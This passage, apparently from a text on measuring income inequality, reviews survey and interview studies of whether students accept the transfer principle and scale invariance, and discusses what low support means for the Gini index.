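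Aymeric and Magdalou collect the results of five later studies that asked a total of about 2,000 students about incomes of (30, 20, 9, 5, 2). Between 54% and 80% agreed that moving 1 unit from the richest person to the poorest reduces inequality, but only 33% to 58% agreed when the unit went from the person with 9 to the person with 5. Between 10% and 26% gave answers that were all consistent with the transfer principle.

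These studies measured judgements about income inequality, whereas the choice rules of Blackorby and colleagues use gains in utility. A student who thinks that a transfer increases inequality might still think it makes society better, perhaps because the receiver needs the money more. Someone else might accept the transfer principle for well-being but not for income.

An axiom also covers every possible distribution, so approving all 40 transfers doesn't show that someone accepts it. One considered answer against it would show that they don't, but Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, found reason to doubt that many answers are considered. She repeated Amiel and Cowell's questionnaire with 131 students in Warsaw, then interviewed some of those who had given puzzling answers.

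The students compared (10, 8, 5) with (20, 16, 10), where every income doubles, and with (15, 13, 10), where everybody gains 5. A relative index stays the same in the first case and an absolute index in the second, but 24% of the Polish students said that inequality stayed the same in both cases. In the interviews, some students admitted that they had marked "the same" or picked an answer at random when in doubt. Others had not noticed a conflict between their answers. When Jancewicz asked them to rank all three distributions together, most put them at different levels of inequality.

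Gajdos holds that there is no objective measure of inequality, and that an index is relevant only to the extent that members of society accept its axioms. On that view, low support for the transfer principle in these surveys counts directly against the Gini index and every generalised Gini. Someone who sees the principle as a claim about justice would instead take low support as a reason to re-examine the argument for it. Jancewicz's interviews suggest that respondents should also have a chance to reconsider.
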